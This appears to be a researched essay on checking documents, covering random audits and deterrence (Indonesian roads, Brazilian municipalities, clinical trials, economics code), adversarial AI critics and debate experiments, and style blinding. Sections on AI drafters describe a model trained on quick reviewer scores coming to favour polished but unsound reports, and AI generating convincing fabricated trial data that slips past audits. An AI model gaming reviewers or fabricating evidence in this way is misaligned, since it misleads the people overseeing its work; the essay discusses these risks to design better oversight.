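Audits can also change what drafters write in the first place. Let *G* be what a drafter gains when an unsound document passes, *F* the penalty if an audit exposes it, *p* the chance of an audit, and *d* the audit's detection rate for unsound documents. Exposure has a probability of *pd* and costs the drafter both the gain and the penalty, so cheating is worth *G* − *pd*(*G* + *F*) on average. If honest work is worth nothing to the drafter, cheating stops paying when

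*p* > *G* / (*d*(*G* + *F*)).

With a gain of 1, a penalty of 4 and a detection rate of 80%, the threshold audit rate is 25%. If audits catch only 40% of unsound documents, the threshold doubles to 50%. An office that can audit only 10% of documents, with an 80% detection rate, needs a penalty of more than 11.5 times the gain.

With no penalty, the threshold is 1/*d*, which is never less than 1. So even auditing every document would not deter anyone, because a drafter who gets caught is no worse off than one who never tried. A journal that rejects bad papers but imposes no other penalty is in roughly this position.

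Assuming that honest work is worth nothing to the drafter is harsh, since an honest report may also win funding. If it is worth 0.5, the threshold in the example falls from 25% to 12.5%. Heavy penalties also fall on honest drafters whenever an auditor wrongly condemns a sound document, so an office that relies on them needs a very low false alarm rate.

### Correcting the cheap scores

An office that gives every document a cheap score can use a few audits to find out how wrong those scores are. Unaudited documents keep their cheap score. For an audited document, the corrected score is

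cheap score + (audit score − cheap score) / *p*.

Dividing by *p* makes up for the documents that nobody audited. The correction happens with probability *p*, so on average it adds exactly the gap between the two scores. The corrected score is therefore an unbiased estimate of the audit score.

A polished but unsound report might score 80 on a quick read and 60 on audit. With a 10% chance of audit, its corrected score is 80 if it isn't audited and 80 − 200 = −120 if it is, which averages 60. The −120 should not be read as a verdict on that report. The variance of the corrected score is the squared gap times (1 − *p*)/*p*, so it grows quickly as audits become rarer. The table shows the spread for this report and for the average of 400 reports like it, if the office selects each one for audit independently.

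| Chance of audit | Corrected score if audited | Standard deviation, one report | Standard deviation, average of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 0 | 35 | 1.7 |
| 10% | −120 | 60 | 3.0 |
| 1% | −1,920 | 199 | 9.9 |

By auditing 10% of reports, the office could learn quite precisely that reports of this type are about 20 points worse than they look, while knowing very little about any one of them. Measuring that gap between the quick readers' scores and the auditors' scores may be the best reason to audit at random, because it shows how much polish misleads the quick readers, and repeating the audits would show whether the gap is growing. However, the corrected average will still be too high if there are flaws that the auditors also miss.

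### Digging up roads in Java

Olken's experiment directly tested deterrence in 608 villages in East and Central Java. Each was about to surface a road with a government grant, typically about $8,800. The villages had to account for every rupiah, and each normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. After the award but before building began, officials in randomly chosen subdistricts learned that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at a public meeting.

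After construction, Olken's engineers dug ten holes at random points in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. They also built four short test roads to measure how much material is lost without theft. Missing spending was 27.7% in the ordinary villages and 19.2% in those expecting an audit.

That difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058), but it is significant when the count includes culverts, walls and other side projects (p = 0.034). One analysis of the roads alone reduces the effect to 4.8 percentage points, so the size is less certain than the direction. Most of the effect seems to have come from the threat of an audit. Auditors visited one village in each audited subdistrict early, during construction, and these villages did not differ significantly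 from those still waiting for their auditors.

Almost a fifth of the money was still missing when an audit was certain. According to the deterrence formula, cheating can be worthwhile even with a certain audit if *d* is less than *G*/(*G* + *F*), and *d* was probably very low. The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as a badly kept ledger (50%), improper tendering (38%) or insufficient receipts (17%). They rarely, if ever, had enough evidence to prosecute. The penalty also seems to have mattered. Olken estimated that only about 6% of spending was missing in audited villages where the village head faced re-election within two years.

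The audits also had side effects. Officials gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors did not check. Another part of the experiment encouraged villagers to watch the spending themselves. In a reanalysis also titled *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) found that this reduced missing spending considerably in villages without an announced audit, but that the effect disappeared in villages with one. Ordinary reviewers might likewise read less carefully if they believe an auditor will check the same documents later.

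An audit cost $335 and reduced theft by an estimated $468 per village. Olken suggests that a 25% or 50% chance of audit might achieve most of the benefit, because the deterrent effect may level off while the cost keeps rising in proportion to the number of audits. His experiment compared only a 4% chance with a 100% chance, so it can't show whether he is right.

### A lottery for Brazilian mayors

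Brazil has tried lower odds on a much larger scale. Since 2003 its federal comptroller has picked municipalities by public lottery and audited their use of federal money. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption* (2017 version) describes teams of 10 to 15 auditors who spend one to two weeks in each place, or about 50 to 150 person-days per audit if they work five-day weeks. The comptroller also chooses at random which projects they inspect, so a mayor can't predict where they will look. A municipality's chance of an audit averages 1.3% in each lottery, but over a mayor's term it ranges from 8.6% to 26.4%, depending on the state.

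In the published version of *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption* (2018), Avis, Ferraz and Finan found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made legal action 20% more likely. They compared municipalities being audited for the first time with others that had been audited before. A lottery chose both groups, so they should have been alike apart from the earlier audit. In the 2017 version, they found no detectable change in mismanagement, such as badly completed paperwork.

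Both groups faced the same odds of being drawn, so the earlier audit probably worked by changing how likely mayors thought they were to be caught and punished. News of audits elsewhere had a similar effect. Each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5% in municipalities with an AM radio station and by 10.4% in those with local television, with no sign of an effect in those without local media. A review office should therefore publish its audits, since drafters who never hear of them have no reason to write differently.

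Fewer corrupt acts on record could also mean that mayors had learned to hide them better. Avis and colleagues tested this in the 2016 version of their paper and found no support for it. They also describe an experiment by Zamboni and Litschig, in which the comptroller told 120 municipalities that 30 of them would be audited in a year's time. This raised the risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points, and the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%. Olken raised the risk by 96 percentage points and cut missing spending by about 30%. The settings and measures differ too much for a close comparison, but the two results fit Olken's guess that moderate audit rates achieve much of the effect.

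In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption*, Ferrali and Kim studied bureaucrats in Brazilian municipalities. The only short-run improvement they found was in managerial practices, in highly corrupt places, for four years after an audit. This is nearly the reverse of the result for municipalities as a whole. Perhaps mayors respond to audits because they have elections and careers to lose, while their staff mostly carry on. For a review office, the equivalent question is whether the penalty reaches whoever decides what goes in the document.

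The auditor also has to be independent. Brazil's auditors are harder to bribe because they are well-paid federal staff who work in teams. The Indian state of Gujarat had to reform a system in which factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors.

### Asking for the raw data

In 2016 the journal *Anaesthesia* decided to screen every randomised trial it received for statistical signs of trouble, according to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables*. The anaesthetist John Carlisle later assessed 526 trials submitted between 2017 and 2020. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* reports that he judged 73 of them (14%) to contain false data and 43 (8%) to be "zombies", trials too seriously flawed to salvage.

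He found false data far more often when he could see the records of individual patients. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* reports that 44% of the trials he examined this way had false data and 26% were wholly fabricated. These rates can't apply to all 526 submitted trials if only 73 had false data, although the paper's wording could suggest that they do. He must therefore have seen individual records for at most about 170 trials, and the rate he found among the others must have been below 14%.

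The raw data probably accounted for most of the difference, though not necessarily all. If the journal tended to ask for data when a trial already looked suspicious, the trials with data would have been worse to begin with. Asking everyone avoids this problem, and *Anaesthesia* did so for nine months from June 2023. For every trial sent for review, an editor emailed the authors to request the patient data and code, and wrote once more to those who didn't reply (Bramley, 2024, *Ask, and it shall be given you*).

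Carlisle's verdicts were also his own judgement. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*, a comment on a similar check of spine-surgery trials, points out that published data can reveal errors and impossible numbers, but that only an investigation can establish whether fraud caused them. A reviewer may not need to know the cause to reject a trial, but an office that wants to impose a penalty needs to know it, because the deterrent depends on punishing the right people.

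This audit may become less effective against AI drafters. A person who invents 200 patients by hand tends to leave traces, such as repeated rows or too many round numbers, but an AI system could generate a more convincing spreadsheet in minutes. The auditor would then have to look beyond the spreadsheet and check with the hospital.

### Running the code again

Some economics journals check whether an author's data and code produce the numbers in the paper. The American Economic Association appointed Lars Vilhuber as its first data editor in 2018, and Vilhuber (2022) reports that in about two years the association verified more than 1,000 articles before acceptance. According to the AEA Data Editor's *Impacts of AEA data editing*, undergraduates do almost all of this work after about 20 hours of training.

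Students can do these checks because they follow a procedure. They check that the files are complete, that the origin of the data is documented, and that the code runs and gives the published results. Vilhuber warns that a package can pass all this and still be "reproducible, but wrong". The Indonesian auditors had a similar problem when they found missing receipts but couldn't prove theft. In the tutor project, the office could hand over a package that passes every check for its comparison of 9 points with 4, but leave out the comprehension test. An audit can find such omissions only if the auditor, rather than the drafter, decides which records to open.

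Finding errors in the analysis takes more skill. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, usually of three people, at seven events in 2024. Each team had up to seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science paper, look for coding errors and propose further tests of the findings. Some papers had errors the organisers already knew about, such as wrongly merged datasets or code that didn't match the article. One group of teams worked without AI, another used ChatGPT as an assistant, and in the third ChatGPT led the work with little human oversight.

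Teams without AI reproduced the results 94% of the time, AI-assisted teams 91%, and AI-led teams 37%. The AI-led teams also took longer and found fewer errors of every type. According to a 2025 version by Brodeur and colleagues, teams without AI found significantly more major errors than the AI-assisted teams, which found 0.4 more per team than the AI-led ones. All participants became co-authors however well their team did, so some may not have tried very hard.

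The 37% figure is out of date because the models of 2024 were much weaker than today's. Brodeur and colleagues call it a likely lower bound on what AI can do. The result for the assisted teams may be less dated, since it partly concerns how people behave when they have an assistant. These teams missed errors that others caught, as did the people who read AI explanations in the CSIRO experiment.

A team of three working for seven hours spends 21 person-hours on a paper, and Brodeur and colleagues put the usual cost of verification at hundreds of dollars per study. In *Editorial screening when science is cheap*, the blogger dyb summarises a paper in which an automated reproduction took 14 minutes, while the fastest of 41 human reanalyses took 40 hours. The automated time is from a single trial, so the ratio could be very different for other papers.

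If the cost does fall that far, offices should run the code for every submission and stop counting this as a deep audit. But drafters could then run the same check before submitting. They could also try many analyses with little effort and report the ones that look good, which, as dyb notes, makes an author's own robustness checks less reassuring. The random audits would have to examine something drafters can't rehearse, such as records not included in the package.

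### Penalties and AI drafters

Audits can affect an AI drafter even if it doesn't care about penalties, because its developer can use the results to change how it is trained. Officials in the villages and municipalities feared disgrace or prison, but an AI system has no salary to lose, and it is unclear whether any comparable fear applies to a language model.

Suppose the developer uses the reviewers' scores as the system's reward. The polished report gets 80 on a quick read, and a plainer, sound one gets 70 from both the quick reader and the auditor. Training on the quick scores favours the polished report. With the corrected scores, the polished report averages 60, so over enough examples training favours the sound one. This works even if the system doesn't understand or anticipate the audit.

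Auditing only a few documents makes the training signal noisy. At a 10% audit rate, the polished report still scores higher nine times out of ten, and the whole correction comes from the rare −120. Developers often limit extreme rewards to keep training stable, which would remove much of the correction. More frequent audits would help, as would averaging over many documents before each change to the model. Telling the drafter's developer anything about how the scoring works is also risky, as a later section discusses.

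Most offices that receive AI-drafted reports have no say in the model's training. They can still penalise the person or company that submitted the report, as the Australian government did when it recovered part of Deloitte's fee. They can also refuse submissions from a particular system or send all of its documents for full review.

When documents are easy to draft, it is important to attach the penalty to the operator. If an office can do ten audits and submissions rise from 100 to 1,000, the chance of audit falls from 10% to 1%. In the earlier example, the penalty for one document would then have to exceed 124 times the gain. But an operator who submits 100 of those 1,000 documents has about a 65% chance of having at least one audited. If a single proven case puts all of the operator's work at risk, submitting many drafts becomes risky again.

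### Drawing lots or following suspicion

Many auditors prefer to check documents where they expect errors or where errors would matter most, as in the targeted checking of clinical trials. If the warning signs are reliable, this catches far more unsound documents than random selection. Suppose five of 100 reports are unsound and a quick screen flags 20, including four of the five. Ten audits chosen at random from all 100 would include 0.5 unsound reports on average, while ten chosen at random from the flagged reports would include two.

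In 2012, Carlisle reported that the patient groups in one researcher's trials were very unlikely to have come from proper random assignment. An investigation followed, and journals retracted 172 of the researcher's papers. Finding those papers by auditing random ones from all of medicine would have taken a very long time.

If reviewers choose which documents to audit by suspicion, drafters can learn what looks suspicious. The team that applied Carlisle's approach to spine surgery said the method would detect fraud "provided it presents as non-random allocation". A forger who knows the test can invent the patients first and then assign them to groups at random. Predictable audit timing may create a similar problem. Avis and colleagues cite work on Puerto Rico, where audit reports published just before elections reduced corruption at first, but the effect faded in later rounds. They contrast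 this with Brazil, where politicians can't predict when they will be audited.

An office that audits only flagged documents also can't correct its quick scores. Unflagged documents have a *p* of zero, so the formula doesn't work for them, and a drafter who knows how to avoid the flags can avoid being audited.

The office could keep some of both benefits by drawing five of its ten audits from the 20 flagged reports and five from the other 80. On average it would audit about one unsound report, half as many as by following suspicion alone and twice as many as by lottery alone. A flagged report would have a 25% chance of audit and an unflagged one about 6%. The correction still works if the office divides each gap by that report's chance of audit, so it has to set and record those chances before the draw.

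## Appointing a second reviewer to attack the document

A reviewer who can't find a flaw may still recognise one when somebody points it out. For example, a reviewer can easily miss the problem with the tutor report's comparison of volunteers with their classmates, but needs no special training to see it once a colleague has written it in the margin. An *adversarial second reviewer* is a person or AI system that an office assigns to find and argue the case against a document. The first reviewer then decides whether that case is sound.

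Deep audits take too many resources to use on more than a few documents, but an office could give every document an opponent, especially now that AI systems can write the criticism. The reviewer relies on the contest between the drafter and the opponent, so they don't have to trust either one. This assumes that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues made the same assumption in 2018, when they proposed that AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

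### From one critique to a full debate

The simplest version is a single written critique. The opponent reads the document and any sources and records the office can supply, then writes a list of criticisms. The reviewer first reads the document and forms a view, then checks each criticism against the page or record it concerns. The drafter takes no part.

In a critique with reply, the drafter sees the opponent's list of objections and answers each one before the reviewer decides. This takes longer, but it protects a sound document from a careless opponent. If the opponent complains that the tutor report omits the number of schools that took part, the project office can point to the report's first sentence, which gives the number.

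A full *debate* has two advocates who argue opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. For the tutor report, the question might be whether the tutor improved the children's reading. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used this procedure:

1. The judge reads the question and states a probability for each of two answers.
2. Both debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's.
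3. The judge comments or asks questions, revises the probabilities, and either stops or pays a small penalty for another round.
4. In each further round the debaters speak in turn. A speech can have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation that the software has matched to the source.

The judge's score is

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the final probability on the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops at once with 50% on each answer scores −1. After two extra rounds, a judge with 90% on the right answer scores about −0.25, and one with 90% on the wrong answer scores about −3.4. Being talked into certainty is therefore costly.

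Researchers measure what the second advocate adds by comparing debate with *consultancy*, in which a single advocate, the consultant, argues for one answer before the same type of judge. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Ordinary review resembles consultancy because the reviewer hears one party argue for one conclusion and can at most question that party.

### Arguing over a story the judge can't read

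The first experiments with people were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a long passage to write one convincing argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, 2022). Judges who hadn't read the full passage did no better with the arguments than without them. The team then added a round of counter-arguments (*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, 2022), and judges still did about as well without any arguments.

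Michael and colleagues had more success a year later. Most of their 19 participants were experienced debaters from New York University, who argued over science fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04), and the debates were about a third shorter. When a human consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges believed the consultant 40% of the time. The average judge scored −0.89 after a debate and −1.24 after a consultancy, and would have scored better in consultancies by always reporting 50% confidence.

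In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models and kept the stories hidden. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with neither. The debate result is close to the 89% that an earlier group of readers achieved with the full text, although on a somewhat different set of questions.

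Khan and colleagues also made the advocates more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one most likely to persuade a judge. As the arguments became more persuasive, AI judges became less accurate with a single consultant, because the wrong answers benefited more, but more accurate with two debaters. This is probably the best evidence for appointing a reviewer to argue against a well-written document, since it suggests that skilled writing does less harm when both sides have it.

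It is less clear how much the result depends on the hidden story. A debater who can quote a decisive sentence from it gives the judge new evidence, which is different from helping the judge reason about evidence they already have. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that Kenton and colleagues tested debate without this advantage in 2024 and found that it did not consistently do better than having judges answer the questions directly.

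Reviewers of real documents are between these two situations. They can read the tutor report, but they can't see the project office's files. An opponent with access to those files, like a debater who has read the story, could produce the missing comprehension test, while one with only the two pages could at best ask whether such a test existed. The office may therefore gain more by giving the opponent access to records than by choosing one who argues better.

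An opponent can have the evidence and still fail to use it. Michael and colleagues examined the wrong verdicts, about 25 for each protocol. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the debater with the right answer had left out important evidence, and in 38% the judge had overlooked a clear argument. In 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. In consultancies, the most common problem was that the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which happened in 52% of the mistakes.

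### When the critic is worth having

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics in a setting where the judge could see everything. The tasks were programming problems and logic puzzles whose answers a computer could check. A stronger model proposed an answer and defended it. The same model, acting separately as critic, then agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model judged whether the answer was correct.

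The researchers also compared the critic with a fairer form of consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own answer and never had to argue for one they knew to be false. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings. In those three, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as it did under consultancy. In the other two, the critic had no detectable effect.

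Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference to two conditions. First, the critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two failed pairings, the two were about equally good at this. Second, the judge has to check the criticism by working through the problem. The judges in the successful pairings nearly always did this. In one failed pairing, the judge checked 67% to 82% of the time without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one, and otherwise tended to summarise the criticism. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so it isn't possible to tell from the experiment which matters more. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general law.

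The second condition is more worrying for a review office. An opponent's critique is supposed to prompt the reviewer to look at the document again, but a busy reviewer might treat it as a reason not to. People who read AI explanations in the CSIRO experiment made a similar mistake. An office could test for this by inserting known errors in a few documents, comparing the reviewer's verdicts with and without the critique, and asking for notes on what they checked.

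Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches, the judges in the three successful pairings reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Khan and colleagues found that extra rounds of debate did not make AI judges more accurate, and in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) judges did as well after one turn as after two. On the hard questions in that experiment, judges were right 56.7% of the time with one consultant, 62.0% with a consultant for each side, and 65.7% with a debate. More than half of the gain seems to have come from just hearing the other side.

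A single independent critique is therefore a sensible default. The independence probably matters, because when Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant with its own answer on the programming tasks, this did not close the gap with debate. All of these results concern the verdict on a finished answer. A later section discusses the separate use of debate to train AI systems.

### Judges who start with the wrong belief

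Reviewers usually bring opinions to a document, so Carro and colleagues chose questions on which people might start out wrong. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges held a false general belief about the topic, which made the false statement more attractive. Each judge chose a statement, read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

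The study used 507 human judges, divided among five conditions. Among those who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, a change well within chance.

The rise is encouraging, but 57.6% is not much higher than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The percentages imply that 38 of the group's 92 people were right before the debate and 53 after it, and 92 people guessing could quite easily get 53 right. The debate seems to have led some people to drop a mistaken belief without making the group reliable.

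The comparison with consultancy is also weaker than it looks. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more mistakes to correct. Afterwards the two groups were nine points apart, which could be due to chance with groups of this size (the consultancy percentages imply 80 people).

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate on one question would improve answers to a related one. For example, someone who learned from a debate that supersonic airliners had carried passengers should do better on a question about a supersonic crash. Accuracy on related questions rose from 50.6% before a debate to 58.4% after it, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). Carro and colleagues nevertheless describe the benefit as transferring, partly because accuracy after the debate was similar on related and original questions. But the margin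 of error on that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so it is weak evidence of transfer.

Combining judges' answers improved accuracy more. When Carro and colleagues reanalysed the individual answers as group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, compared with 62.5% under ordinary voting. Some of this gain comes simply from combining votes. If three judges are each right 57.6% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 61% of the time. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. An office with three reviewers should probably collect their verdicts separately and count them before they meet.

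AI judges were less dependable. With no instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% accuracy after reading the debates, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. An office that automates both the opponent and the judge could get worse verdicts than it would with no opponent.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested people with stronger opinions. They asked 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about the disease were true. Debate between two copies of GPT-4o raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Sceptics improved under both protocols, and for them debate's advantage over consultancy was small and not statistically significant. Most of the difference came from the mainstream judges,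 who went from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates.

In both experiments, the opponent seems to help most by protecting or restoring a correct judgement that one-sided argument or a false belief would otherwise have undermined. A reviewer with no view of the subject might gain less from a debate. All of these tests gave the judge two answers, only one of them correct, whereas a report can be wrong in several ways at once or sound except for one weak paragraph.

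### Statisticians and devil's advocates

Medical journals have long used statistical reviewers, who resemble opponents in that they read a paper mainly for its design and analysis, where ordinary reviewers miss many errors. In a randomised trial at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica*, adding a statistical reviewer improved the quality of papers, while suggesting a reporting checklist to the ordinary reviewers had no clear effect. The researchers rated each manuscript before and after review and did not count planted errors, so the trial gives no detection rate. Still, it is consistent with the finding by Elasky and colleagues that a critic needs to know something the judge doesn't.

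A statistician usually believes their own criticisms, but an assigned opponent may not. In small groups, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a person who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than one playing devil's advocate on instruction. Original thinking isn't the same as detecting flaws, and assigned opposition worked in Michael and colleagues' debates even though one debater in each was defending an answer they knew to be wrong. But an opponent who must attack will attack every document, so the reviewer learns nothing from the mere existence of a critique. If the opponent may also report that the document looks sound, as the critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment could, their objection is better evidence of a flaw.

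### AI critics and what they get wrong

The first AI critics were models that wrote comments for human evaluators. The best known is CriticGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 to criticise computer code. Elasky and colleagues note that critiques of this type helped people find flaws in code and summaries, but that the models sometimes reported problems that didn't exist.

More recent systems can read a whole paper, its supplements and its code. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them with the official human reviewers of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI systems reviewed the manuscripts as they stood before peer review. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms, and chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

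| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The AI systems made more mistaken criticisms than the best human but wasted less of the authors' time on trivial ones. Each AI system could make at most five criticisms, while the humans had no limit. Kim and colleagues consider this a stricter test for the AI systems, although a reviewer limited to five criticisms may also choose better ones.

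About a quarter of the AI systems' criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned, and 82% of those were correct. Some came from reading the code, which one expert wrote that they didn't normally do because it would take too long. Only about a quarter of one human reviewer's points appeared in another's review.

A panel of AI opponents would be less varied than a panel of humans. Two AI systems made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in about 21% of possible pairings of their comments, compared with about 3% for two humans. A second AI opponent will therefore tend to repeat the first, and agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two people. One AI opponent and one human would probably raise a wider range of criticisms.

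The largest group of expert comments on the false alarms, 54 in all, concerned criticisms that ignored what is normal in the field. For example, GPT-5.2 faulted a particle physics paper because outsiders couldn't reproduce its analysis from the published details, but the expert explained that CERN collaborations keep those details internal and nobody expects the authors to publish them. Another 46 comments concerned demands that were too harsh or beyond the paper's scope.

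In 37 comments, experts described an AI system complaining that something was missing when the paper contained it. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the study included the correction, with an equation and several lines of explanation. A reviewer who knew the field would have found this criticism plausible, because the bias is real and many papers probably neglect it.

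The share of criticisms that are wrong differs from the false alarm rate, but the errors add up over a review. If each criticism has an independent 86% chance of being correct, a list of five will contain at least one mistake 53% of the time. A reviewer who rejected any document with an unanswered criticism would turn away a lot of sound work. The experts' ratings were also imperfect, since two experts rating the same criticism agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time.

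Kim and colleagues have since used an AI system to score newer models by the experts' criteria. 94% of GPT-5.4's criticisms passed, but it raised only 27% of the good points that human reviewers had made. Claude Opus 4.7 raised 39% of them, and 71% of its criticisms passed. The AI grader may be lenient, since it passed 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, while the human experts had passed 60%. Even if the scores are accurate, they suggest that an office still has to choose between a reviewer that is usually right and one that finds more problems but makes more mistakes.

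The study is better evidence of how useful an AI opponent's comments are than of how often such an opponent would catch a fatal flaw. All 82 papers were eventually published, so most were presumably sound or easy to repair, and the researchers planted no errors.

### When the opponent is the persuasive one

A second reviewer appointed to attack a document can mislead the first reviewer as easily as the drafter can. The second reviewer is another skilled writer who wants to win and who, if the document is sound, may be arguing for something false. In experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), true and false arguments from AI systems were equally persuasive to people who had little confidence in their first answer. People who were already confident of the truth resisted false arguments better. A mistaken critic is therefore most likely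 to mislead reviewers who ask for help because they are unsure.

Rahman and colleagues found that consultants often misled judges when nobody argued the other side. When a consultant argued for a false answer to a judge who had started with the right one, the judge kept the right answer only 49% of the time. Consultants arguing for the right answer did better, persuading judges who had started with the wrong one 75% of the time. In debates, between 12% and 20% of the judges who started out right ended up wrong, depending on how confident they had been.

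A lone critique of a sound document is less one-sided than a consultancy, because the document contains the arguments in its own favor. But the document was finished before the critique was written, so it contains no reply to the critique.

One safeguard is to require every criticism to point to a place the reviewer can check, such as a sentence, a table, a line of code or a page in a source. Khan and colleagues tested something similar with AI judges. The judges were least accurate when debaters could only write arguments, more accurate when debaters could also use quotations that software had matched to the story, and most accurate when debaters could only use quotations. Letting debaters write their own prose mostly helped the side that was wrong. Khan and colleagues kept the prose because people find it easier to read, but a review office could put the quotation first and limit the comment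 on it to a sentence or two.

Requiring the opponent to point to a specific place removes invented evidence but not bad judgement. Kim and colleagues made their AI reviewers support every criticism with quotations, and 14% to 18% of the criticisms were still incorrect or unclear. The complaint about particle physics quoted the paper but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The requirement also works poorly for omissions, because there is nothing to point to. The opponent could instead say where the missing item should be and which files they searched for it. A later section covers bad arguments that have no error anyone can locate.

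A reviewer may wrongly claim that something is missing, which is a good reason to let the drafter reply. Extra speeches made little difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, but the judges there had a short problem and a proposed answer in view. The manuscripts in Kim and colleagues' study averaged almost 9,000 words, often with supplements and code, and the air pollution researchers could have answered the complaint by giving a line number. If the office limits replies to the location of the relevant evidence, the drafter has little chance to win by eloquence.

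Another safeguard is to score the opponent on false alarms as well as on flaws found. Suppose the opponent gains 1 point for each real flaw and loses *c* points for each false one. Reporting a suspected flaw then pays only if the chance that it is real exceeds

*c* / (1 + *c*).

With no penalty, the opponent should report every suspected flaw. With a penalty of 1, they should report only flaws that are more likely than not to be real, and with a penalty of 4, only flaws they are at least 80% sure of. A high penalty will reduce false alarms but also suppress some correct suspicions, so the office should set it according to how much harm an undetected flaw would do.

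None of these experiments tested such a penalty, so the case for it is mostly theoretical. The nearest evidence comes from Elasky and colleagues' study, where critics were free to agree and erred more often by approving wrong answers than by inventing objections. Deciding which criticisms were false is also difficult in practice. If the reviewer decides, a persuasive opponent will collect points for flaws that don't exist. The office could instead score opponents on the documents it audits in depth and on a few others it already knows are sound.

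## Hiding style, author and result from the reviewer

A well-written critique can win over a reviewer just as a well-written report can, so an office might prefer to remove the influence of style. *Style blinding* means removing or adjusting for wording, length and layout so that they can't affect the score. An office might also hide the author's name and whether the result is good news, because these, like style, aren't evidence that the conclusion is right. This approach assumes that reviewers can judge a document on its merits and mostly need fewer distractions.

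Researchers can test part of this view directly by changing only a document's wording, or only its main result, and checking whether the scores change.

### Templates, rewriters and deleted names

The simplest method is a fixed template. Every drafter fills in the same boxes, each with a word limit, for details such as who took part, how they were chosen, everything that was measured and each result. This leaves little room for style and makes omissions harder. For example, the tutor project's office would have to lie to leave the comprehension test out of a box headed "every test the children took".

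In the nearest test of this idea, researchers gave the template to the reviewers instead, training early-career reviewers to use COBPeer, a tool that takes them through the items a report of a randomised trial should contain. These reviewers detected 86% of incompletely reported items, compared with 20% for the journals' usual review. They also caught 61% of cases in which authors had switched the trial's main outcome, compared with 11%. But the false alarm rate rose from 23% to 39% for the items, and from 2% to 23% for switched outcomes. A template probably helps most with flaws that its designer foresaw.

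To hide the style of documents that arrive as free prose, a person or language model has to rewrite them all in one plain style before the reviewer sees them. An assistant can delete names and employers in a few minutes. The office can also withhold the results until the reviewer has judged the method. Alternatively, it can let the reviewer see everything and adjust the scores afterwards, if it knows how much style affects them.

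### The same research in better prose

Feld, Lines and Ross (2024), in *Writing matters*, measured how much language editing improves a paper's chances. They offered economics PhD students free editing in exchange for a paper, and received 30 papers (Conversable Economist, *Better writing is perceived as better thinking*, 2024). Editing took about six hours per paper, according to the blog Editing Research. Thirty economists then judged ten papers each, five original and five edited, and nobody saw both versions of the same paper.

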